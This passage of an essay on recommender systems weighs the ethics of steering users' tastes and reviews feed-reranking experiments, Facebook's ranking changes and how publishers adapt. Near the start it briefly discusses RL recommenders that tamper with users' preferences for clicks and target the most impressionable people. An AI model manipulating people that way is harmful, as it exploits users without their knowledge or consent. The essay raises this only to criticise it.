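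Being open with users does not always put them off new things. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week experiment, covering tens of millions of people, in which a streaming service showed some members explanations alongside recommendations. Compared with members who saw no explanations, the group's viewing shifted by 0.2% toward titles they had not watched before, and the share of visits in which they found something to play rose by 0.3%. These effects are tiny, and explaining why someone might like a film is different from disclosing a plan to change their taste.

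Users' approval after a change in what they want can't be enough to justify it, because Bob the believer is glad that someone showed him what he takes to be the truth. Approval beforehand is better evidence, but requiring it would rule out some changes that people are later right to value, since few of us can judge an interest we don't yet have. Requiring both protects users strongly but still rules out those changes. The fan may be indifferent to local politics now and grateful later, and a strict rule would then depend on whether indifference counts as consent. It seems reasonable to count it as consent to a few articles that he can easily skip, and to ask for a clear yes before a month-long plan.

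Defenders of proactive recommendation can reply, correctly, that every feed shapes preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the same point in both papers, and add in the later one that ignoring influence does not make it go away. This refutes the claim that an engagement feed leaves people as they were, but it does not make all influence equal. A system with a target searches for whatever works on each person, and Zhu and colleagues' version estimates how impressionable each person is and pushes the most impressionable hardest. An ordinary feed might change the same person by accident, but it wouldn't search for the easiest way to do it. An RL system that tampers with users for clicks is objectionable for the same reason, even if nobody at the company intended it.

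### The case for and against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Steering people's tastes is an unusual form of it because it changes the people choosing rather than their options.

One argument for changing what users want is that earlier recommendations may have shaped their present tastes. If years of engagement-driven ranking taught someone to want quarrels, respecting that want preserves the effect of the earlier ranking. People also can't want what they have never come across. The celebrity videos in Luo and colleagues' experiment suggest that a recommender can keep withholding something people would enjoy because it never tests whether they would enjoy it. And many people are grateful to a parent or teacher who insisted on a book or an instrument they would have refused.

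Parents and teachers, though, know the child, are responsible for the result and usually have nothing to sell. A platform knows an adult mainly through clicks, the very evidence paternalists distrust, and it has its own interests. A company allowed to reshape users' tastes for their benefit can use the same software to make them prefer whatever is cheapest to supply, and its measures of satisfaction might rise in both cases. Adults may also reasonably want to keep tastes that do them no good, because those tastes are theirs.

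Some arguments for steering users aren't paternalistic. A resident who never reads about the council still votes on its budget, and other people live with the result. This is a good reason to show him the budget report, but a weaker reason to try to change what he wants without telling him. Democratic decisions are supposed to depend on what citizens think, and a hidden programme to change their interests gives whoever runs it an influence that citizens can't see or challenge.

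The objections are weakest when a user has chosen the goal, can see the sequence of recommendations leading to it, and can leave it. For other users, the system can display the budget report prominently and explain honestly why it is there, which gives the fan a chance to become interested but leaves him free to scroll past. A hidden sequence of recommendations might change more people's interests, but so far this has been tried only on simulated users.

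## Experiments that put more news and constructive posts in feeds

Platforms rarely let outsiders change how they rank posts, so researchers who want to test a different feed on real people need other methods. Many ask participants to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before they see it. Others build their own feed or ask people to follow particular accounts. In the experiments below, researchers randomly choose who gets the altered feed, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to it.

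### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose three from a competition, with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election, and had a final sample of 9,386 people.

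When a participant opened a feed on a desktop computer, the extension sent the text of the first 50 or so posts to the team's server. The server could reorder the posts, remove some or add others. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in the platform's order, so every group had the same delay.

The table shows what each ranker did and how its users differed from the control group. The first three results are in standard deviations, and the last is in minutes a day across the three platforms. An asterisk marks differences that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

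| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Reported experience | News knowledge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.041 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 | −0.06 |
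| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 | 0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.30* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 | −0.03 |
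| **All five together** | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 | −0.19 |

Polarisation here means affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Participants rated voters of each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and said how comfortable they were having friends in each party. An index combining these measures fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the altered feeds had no effect.

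On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but this result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

About half of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other party. Someone who thinks parties need loyal supporters might not count the cooling as an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

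Active time in the monitored browser fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (roughly 7% of an average of about 5.5 minutes) and by 0.20 on Reddit (11% of 1.8), but rose by 0.32 on X (11% of 3). *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, says that nobody knows why it rose on X. The title is fair for X, but Facebook would probably regard a 7% fall in use as a serious loss.

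### Adding news without adding knowledge

The Add News ranker comes closest to the proposal that recommenders should promote journalism. All 95 of its outlets had high reliability ratings from two companies that assess news sources. The ranker weighted left-leaning outlets at 25%, moderate ones at 50% and right-leaning ones at 25%. News could make up at most 15% of the posts a person saw in a day, and the ranker removed no posts to make room for it.

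It also matched the news to each participant. The software took 50 posts the platform had recently served to that person and found the five news posts most similar to each one. It then queued the 50 news posts that appeared most often in those sets of five.

This matching ignored politics, so a balanced pool of outlets did not guarantee a balanced feed. Someone whose feed was full of conservative commentary could have received mainly stories on subjects that conservative outlets often cover. The fall in polarisation might therefore have come from seeing the other side's news, seeing more news of any kind, or seeing fewer quarrels near the top of the page.

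The fall in reported experience was larger than the fall in polarisation. The survey asked whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something, or seen content they considered "bad for the world". Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news may put people in a bad mood, and that the ranker displaced posts people valued. Add News, however, could only push those posts further down the feed. The index may be a poor guide to whether the news was worth having, since an accurate report of an atrocity could lower it.

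To measure knowledge, the team showed people five recent political headlines, two or three of which it had altered, and asked which events had happened. The Add News group scored 0.089 standard deviations lower than the control group, with a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.04. The result is compatible with no change or a modest loss, and makes a substantial gain unlikely.

One possible reason is that the test covered the top national stories, while the ranker chose news to suit each person's feed. A basketball fan could have learned a lot about the finances of basketball without learning whether an Azerbaijan Airlines plane had crashed. People also received less of this news than the length of the experiment suggests. Add News started on 5 October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. The software that collected Facebook posts then broke down in the week before the election. The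 final survey took place in January, after just over three months of added news.

Across all five rankers, news knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats, while Democrats showed no significant change. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be a fluke, but it is worth checking whether it recurs before promoting news on a large scale.

### A small effect in an unusual sample

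More than 255,000 people started the recruitment survey. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered the first survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People with and without altered feeds dropped out at similar rates, so comparing the two groups is probably fair. But people willing to keep a research extension in their browser for months may differ from other users. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way, and 43% had a degree.

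The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds. X seems to have contributed more to the fall in polarisation than the other platforms did. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the estimated fall was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero.

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 40%. A strict correction for this lowers the threshold for each outcome from 0.05 to 0.005. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for reported experience. The findings that people enjoyed their feeds less and spent more time on X would therefore remain significant after the correction, but the fall in polarisation would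 not.

All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which supports the result, but less strongly than five independent comparisons would, because all five share one control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarised for some other reason, every ranker would appear to reduce polarisation.

According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project planned to have enough people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The largest effects on polarisation were less than half that size. When a real effect is close to the limit of what a study can detect, estimates that reach statistical significance tend to be too high, so the figures for Add News and for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic may be exaggerated. The five algorithms cannot be ranked from these data, because the difference between the best and the worst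 is well within the range of chance.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because it would reach phones, people who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and creators might adapt. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of it. The ranker changed individual participants' feeds without changing what the friends, journalists and politicians in those feeds posted. Some of the team are now building recommenders for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, which should make a fuller test possible.

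### Teaching YouTube that a user likes news

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension that played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes while a participant's browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. YouTube added these videos to the participant's history and adjusted its recommendations in response.

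The researchers first tried the method on 8,600 "sock puppets", automated browsers that replayed real people's viewing histories. Adding news videos equal to 10% of a history increased the share of news in recommendations by a factor of 1.86. They then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month and analysed data from the 1,188 who watched enough videos. The hidden videos played only in the second and third weeks.

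| Group with hidden news videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of viewing | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news made up 4.2% of viewing in the first week and 3.6% in the next two. The treatment therefore changed exposure to news a great deal. On average, treated users watched one more news video per active day than control users, and they did not use YouTube less.

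In the fourth week, YouTube kept recommending news at the higher rate, but viewing fell by half. For most participants, that week coincided with Christmas or New Year, which Yu and colleagues offer as an explanation. The appeal of the extra news may also have been wearing off, but one further week isn't enough to tell.

A third group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. The banner had no detectable effect on viewing. Participants already agreed that watching news mattered, with an average score of 4.05 out of 5, but they chose to watch other things, and their choices depended heavily on what was readily available.

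After the intervention, conservatives watched a more mixed set of news videos, but their choices were still well to the right of what YouTube recommended to them. On a scale where positive numbers mean a right-leaning slant, the average slant of the recommended videos fell from 0.25 to 0.16, and that of the videos they watched fell from 0.56 to 0.30.

None of this had a detectable effect on political participation, polarisation, support for democratic norms or the ability to judge whether claims were true. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on viewing, because the analysis related people's answers to how much news they had watched, which they partly chose for themselves, and because the survey came after only two weeks. Yu and colleagues compare a feed that follows taste alone to a diet of ice cream and cake, and they accept that the project depends on a view of what citizens ought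 to watch.

### Asking people to follow the news

People can also change their feeds by following different accounts. In early 2018, Levy offered American Facebook users subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2021). A control group got no offer. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

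Of the 37,494 people who joined, 17,635 answered a second survey about two months later. Levy compared people offered outlets from the opposing side with people offered outlets from their own. The thermometer gap between the parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered opposing outlets, and an estimated 0.96 degrees smaller among those who subscribed. Their political opinions did not change detectably.

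This comparison is between two kinds of news, so it doesn't measure the effect of seeing news rather than none. Levy also compared both groups with the control group, and the opposing outlets seemed to account for the difference. But people in the control group were more likely to finish the study, which makes that comparison less reliable. Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had subscribed, so a user who asks for opposing views may not get many of them.

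Following the news had a clearer effect on knowledge in an experiment in France and Germany. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and switch on notifications. The treated group followed news organisations, while the control group followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. People who followed the news knew more about current affairs, were better at telling true stories from false ones and trusted the news more. They spent no less time on the platforms, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*.

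A smaller experiment, with 350 people, had a similar result. In *Effects of Infotainment Features in Instagram News Stories on Knowledge*, Wirz (2026) had participants spend a week following an Instagram account made for the study and then take a test. Every group that followed the account knew more than the control group. Wirz notes that earlier research on other social media, such as Facebook, had found no such benefit.

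People learned from two accounts on Instagram but not from 95 outlets in the Challenge, perhaps because notifications are hard to miss and Altay and colleagues' participants knew they were following the news. Posts that appear in a feed unannounced are easy to scroll past. The tests in the European study may also have matched the news more closely. Neither experiment separates these causes. A platform that wanted its users to learn something might do better to offer them a news account openly than to add articles to their feeds unannounced. The open offer would also raise fewer objections about hidden steering.

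### Showing people less hostility

Some experiments instead make unpleasant posts less prominent. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, studied 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A large language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension showed participants more or fewer of them. Seeing fewer made people warmer toward the other party, and seeing more made them colder, by more than two degrees on the feeling thermometer in each case. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly.

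The effect ran in both directions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one design. The result also confirms the old worry that a control for reducing anger could be used to increase it. The study was too short to show whether the change would persist.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree effect with 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues and 0.96 in Levy, and see the start of a replicable result. The three figures agree in direction but measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues report feelings toward the other party, while the other two studies report the gap between feelings toward the two parties. Levy's 0.96 also applies only to people who accepted the offer, whereas the Challenge's 1.5 covers everyone in the altered groups, however much of the altered feed they saw. Levy's 0.58, which covers everyone who received an offer, is therefore the better comparison.

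Researchers could control the whole feed on Bluesky. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to politically extreme users and very frequent posters, reduced toxic posts and favoured constructive dialogue.

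After the election, the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage than the newest-first feed. Its users also perceived about 4.5 points more dislike of the other party and enjoyed Bluesky less. Compared with the engagement feed, the diversified feed contained 6% to 7% less material that sets groups against each other or appeals to morality and emotion. People enjoyed it at least as much as before, but it had no significant effect on animosity. Brady and colleagues had designed the study to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the Challenge.

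The diversified feed made people better at judging what their peers considered acceptable. The researchers had expected people to overestimate others' tolerance of toxic political posts, but people underestimated it. Some users may therefore have learned that their peers minded such posts less than they had thought.

### Large changes that moved no attitudes

The best-known null results come from experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Stray and colleagues, the changes included showing posts chronologically, removing reshared posts and showing less from politically like-minded sources. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later analysis of the same project, reports that several months of about 70% less exposure to sources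 that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

The 70% cut changed little in most feeds, because most people saw few posts from such sources to begin with. If 2% of a feed comes from them, a 70% cut removes 14 posts in 1,000. Add News could change up to 150 posts in 1,000. This is one reason to expect more from adding good material than from removing bad material for the average user. It doesn't apply to the few people whose feeds contained a lot of misinformation.

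The Challenge's team explains the contrast with its own results differently, saying that the experiments tested different algorithms. A chronological feed removes the platform's preference for engaging posts but does not promote constructive ones instead. Showing fewer posts from like-minded sources makes room for posts from the other side, but these may be its angriest.

Critics have also pointed out that Meta had emergency ranking measures in force around the 2020 election, meant to limit misinformation and incitement. If these made the control group's feeds cleaner than usual, the experiments may have understated the harm done by the everyday algorithm. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison with the feeds people had that autumn, but that comparison cannot settle what the ordinary feed does, which is the question most readers care about.

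Stray and colleagues describe an experiment by Gauthier and co-authors, published in 2026, that switched users between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and did not change affective polarisation. Turning off Meta's ranking likewise had little effect on how people felt about their political opponents. These experiments provide less evidence about the effects of a ranking designed to change those feelings.

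### What a learning system would have to work with

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to train a recommender to pursue a social goal. The Challenge's rankers used classifiers, fixed weights and sampling rules. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find hostile posts, and Brady and colleagues' alternative feed combined several filters. Levy changed only which accounts people followed, as did Altay and colleagues.

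The YouTube study comes closest to testing a reinforcement learning (RL) system trained to promote news, since YouTube has used RL in parts of its recommender. But Yu and colleagues changed the viewing history, which is part of what such a system treats as the state, and left the reward as it was. The study therefore shows that a large commercial recommender will supply more news if a user appears to want it, but not what the same system would do if it were rewarded for recommending news.

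No one has yet directly tested on real users whether reinforcement learning can steer a feed toward socially valuable content. It would be worth using only if it found sequences of posts that improved people's knowledge or attitudes more than a fixed rule does, such as the one in Add News.

This is difficult because the effects are small. Detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations in a simple comparison of final scores requires about 21,500 people in each group. The Challenge needed fewer people because it also measured how each person changed. An RL system would also have to work out which posts caused the change, using a survey that most participants did not finish.

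Designers would therefore probably reward something more plentiful, such as the share of news in a feed or a score for constructive language. Uprank Bridging moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, a large change by its own measure, but had no detectable effect on polarisation. An RL system rewarded with that score could do very well in training and make just as little difference to how people felt.

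Even with perfect measurements, designers would have to choose how much weight to give each outcome. If the estimates for the Add News ranker are right, it reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations and worsened people's reported experience by 0.068. A designer who weighted the two equally in the reward would reject the ranker. To accept it, the designer would have to give polarisation more than one and a half times as much weight as experience.

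Simulated users could provide cheaper training data. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had 13,835 users, each simulated by a language model, browse feeds of 40 real posts from X. Adding two news posts raised the share of the simulated users' likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news from 1.1% to 7.6%. Moving the same two posts to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%. The results for added posts were in the same direction as those of Yu and colleagues. Li and colleagues present the method as a way to choose candidates for human trials, not as a replacement for them.

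In a field experiment, *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) found that placing environmental news more prominently also made real readers more likely to select it, engage with it and remember it, without making them less satisfied. But real users would probably not give two-fifths of their likes and comments to two news posts out of 40. Each simulated user reads the whole feed before deciding what to do, whereas a person scrolls, gets distracted and often does nothing. An RL system trained on such agents might learn to put news at the top of every feed, even if the public is much less interested in news than the agents were.

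## What platforms changed and how publishers responded

Unlike a researcher's browser extension, which changes what a few thousand people see, a platform-wide ranking change also affects which posts are worth writing. Facebook's changes are the best documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many of its internal documents in 2021.

### Facebook's reward for conversation

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an investigation of the company's internal documents, reports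 a second motive that Facebook publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new measure was a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Emoji reactions, which included an angry face, earned more than likes because, according to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

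Under this kind of scoring, a quarrel can earn as many points as a conversation. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

The change worked by Facebook's business measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The results were much weaker for well-being, which was the stated aim. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook had published no outcomes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, includes some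 internal results. In one test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In other surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to reshares. The ranking raised a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. False and violent material was unusually common in such chains. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this boost for civic and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing it more widely. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch the change if it materially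 reduced "meaningful social interaction", a metric introduced as a proxy for well-being.

According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, Facebook reduced the weight it gave the angry-face reaction in ranking posts in stages, eventually to zero. Internal research had linked the reaction to misinformation and low-quality news.

### A temporary boost for better news

Facebook also had a secret score for each news publisher, called "news ecosystem quality", based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally had little influence on the feed. Several days after the November 2020 US election, as false claims of fraud spread fast, Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that CNN, the New York Times and NPR then became much more visible, while highly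 partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

Some employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Facebook removed the boost within weeks, and its spokesman said the boost had been a temporary measure to limit false claims about the election, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. The episode shows that a company can shift attention between publishers in days by changing one weight. Neither report mentions any measurement of whether users became better informed.

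### Less politics, then more

In February 2021, a month after the riot at the US Capitol, Facebook began testing feeds with less political content. It said people did not want politics to take over their feeds. In *Political Content in Feeds*, a company announcement with updates up to 2025, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) wrote that politics made up only about 3% of what people in the United States saw, but argued that even a small share could affect someone's whole experience. Facebook exempted content from official health agencies and government services.

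From August 2021, Facebook gave less weight to the chance that a user would comment on or share a political post, and more to the chance of negative feedback. It warned that the change would affect public affairs content broadly and might affect publishers' traffic. In surveys, people with the new ranking said they saw less of the content they did not find valuable, and in July 2022 Facebook applied it worldwide. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that Facebook had also considered ending all recommendations of political content but decided against it. According to The Washington Times (2023), the more extreme limits were reportedly less popular with users.

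Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed the policy on 7 January 2025. It said it would rank political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views, and would recommend more political content to people who responded to it. Users can still change a setting to see less political content.

Few users will change a setting for political content. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users touch such controls. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The default therefore determines how much political content most people see.

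Neither policy defined good political content. Under the reduction, predicted comments and shares no longer raised the ranking of either an investigation of a minister or an insult to him, though the insult probably lost more from the change. Since the reversal, engagement has again helped determine which ranks higher.

Meta's more recent changes leave the choice to individual users. In October 2026, Facebook let users add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot in ordinary language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When the workshop discussed this idea two years earlier, some participants hoped it would make controls more useful, but others doubted that people who rarely use buttons to adjust their feeds would write out a request.

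### YouTube, X and TikTok

YouTube began revising its measure of success before Facebook did. In 2012 it stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer term more users kept coming back. YouTube later trained models to recognise "authoritative" videos and "sensationalistic tabloid" ones, and to predict how viewers would answer a survey about each video. One version of that survey offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Ordinary five-point scales are of little use because nearly everyone picks four or five.

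When YouTube lowered the scores of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from a book that quotes Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, so the company is reporting on its own success.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual items. One said that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with their actual answers, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Surveys seem to be less common outside the largest companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls their use in recommendation "far from pervasive".

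YouTube's engineers still described satisfaction as the main reward in their 2024 account of its ranking system. X still ranks posts by predicted behaviour. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited X's earlier ranking and found that it amplified emotional posts hostile to other groups, compared with a chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the group under attack. The problem appears to have persisted through several rewrites of the code. In *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bonk (August 2026) reported similar results for "ragebait", posts written to make people angry.

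TikTok's best-known step was to add a separate feed for science and maths videos in the United States in 2023. A separate feed does not change how the main feed is ranked, so it mostly serves people who already want to learn something.

### How ranking changes what people publish

Publishers can respond to a platform's ranking weights without knowing them, because they can see which of their posts spread. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking gives some messages more reach, the people who post learn which ones, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. If so, ranking could do serious damage over several years even if short experiments are right to find little effect on users' beliefs.

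Something like this seems to have happened after Facebook's 2018 change. Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official that autumn to say that divisive posts were spreading while articles on animals and self-care struggled to spread. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Politicians told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm. Parties in Spain said that they tried not to attack opponents harshly but that "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform.

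These accounts are detailed and agree across countries and political sides, but they come from people with a motive to blame Facebook. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart, and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. A political party that has turned nasty may also prefer to blame an algorithm.

Outside measurements are consistent with this account but do not prove it. A 2019 report by the tracking company NewsWhip, summarised by Nieman Lab, found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had become more prominent and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab added that this material might have risen anyway. A study of American party pages found that Republican groups gained after the change although Democratic ones posted more often, but its researchers told Engadget they could not establish the cause without seeing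 the algorithm.

There is also evidence that publishers seeking reactions would have some incentive to post lower-quality news even without algorithmic ranking. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* (2025) covers more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and compares posts by the same user. On every platform, a user's links to lower-quality news got more engagement on average than the same user's links to better news, even where no algorithm ranked the feed. Ranking by engagement adds to the incentive, because posts that get reactions are then shown to more people.

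### Why tests on individual users miss it

Suppose that 20% of new posts on a platform are divisive, and that the ranking gives each one twice the exposure of a non-divisive post. Divisive posts then fill 33% of what people see. Suppose also that publishers copy the mix people see in each round, so that 33% of the next round's posts are divisive and the share keeps rising. In each round, the company tests a ranking without the preference on 1% of its users, whose feeds have the same share of divisive posts as the pool of new posts.

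| Round | Divisive share of the pool, and of test users' feeds | Divisive share of ordinary feeds | Effect the test finds | Full effect of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 13 points | 13 points |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 17 points | 30 points |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 17 points | 47 points |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 13 points | 60 points |

The last column compares ordinary feeds with a platform that never favoured divisive posts, where the share would have stayed at 20%. The effect measured by the test is smaller in the fourth round than in the third, although the full effect has grown. Both groups of users draw on the same pool of posts, and 1% of the audience is too small a group for any publisher to change what it writes.

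Real publishers would copy less faithfully, because some have reputations to protect and a style loses its appeal when everyone adopts it. But the bias remains whenever publishers respond at all, and it affects most of the experiments on real feeds. The study that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had more than 15,000 participants, and AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that it found no effect even among those who had been seeing the most misinformation. But the sources kept the rest of their audience, so they had almost no reason to change. Cunningham and colleagues give the same warning about the platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers.

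The bias can also hide benefits. If a platform rewarded careful local reporting for all its users, more publishers might pay for it, but a trial on a few thousand users would miss that effect.

To measure the supply effect, a company would have to change the ranking for a whole market, or the reward for randomly chosen publishers, and then study what the affected publishers post. Facebook extended its tests on political content to Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland in 2021, but in its updates it reported only how users reacted, not what publishers there went on to write. The evidence on how publishers respond therefore still consists mainly of testimony and trends.

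### Why publishers imitate marks of quality

When a platform rewards good content, publishers can respond by improving their work or by imitating whatever the platform measures. Suppose a high score for careful reasoning earns an article an extra £200 in advertising, a real investigation costs £3,000, and a language model can rewrite a rumour in a measured tone for a few pence. The extra £200 covers the rewrite but not the investigation. As more publishers choose the rewrite, a high score becomes weaker evidence of quality.

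Platforms have already changed how they detect clickbait several times, and publishers have adapted each time. When headlines written for clicks filled their feeds, platforms began using signals that were harder to fake, such as how long a reader stayed on a page before returning and how many clicks a post got for each share. These signals were still too crude, so most large platforms adopted trained classifiers. Stray and colleagues describe the labelled examples used to train them as "evolving", since a classifier needs new ones as publishers change their methods.

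The easiest way to imitate a successful post is to copy it. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted material that had already done well elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the text would give a copy the same score as the original, so platforms also try to detect unoriginal posts.

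A publisher's history is harder to fake than its style. Facebook has used the amount of traffic a site gets from outside Facebook as a sign of quality, and a site needs real readers to score well on this measure. But a new local paper with honest reporters and few readers also scores badly.

Opponents can also exploit negative marks. Facebook built a detector for "hate bait", posts that stay within its rules but attract floods of hateful comments, but applied it only to groups. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, argued that using it on public pages could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour, and that enemies of a page could reduce its reach by filling it with abuse. Employees gave Roose and colleagues another reason, which was that the detector would mainly have affected right-wing publishers.

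### Whether quality pays

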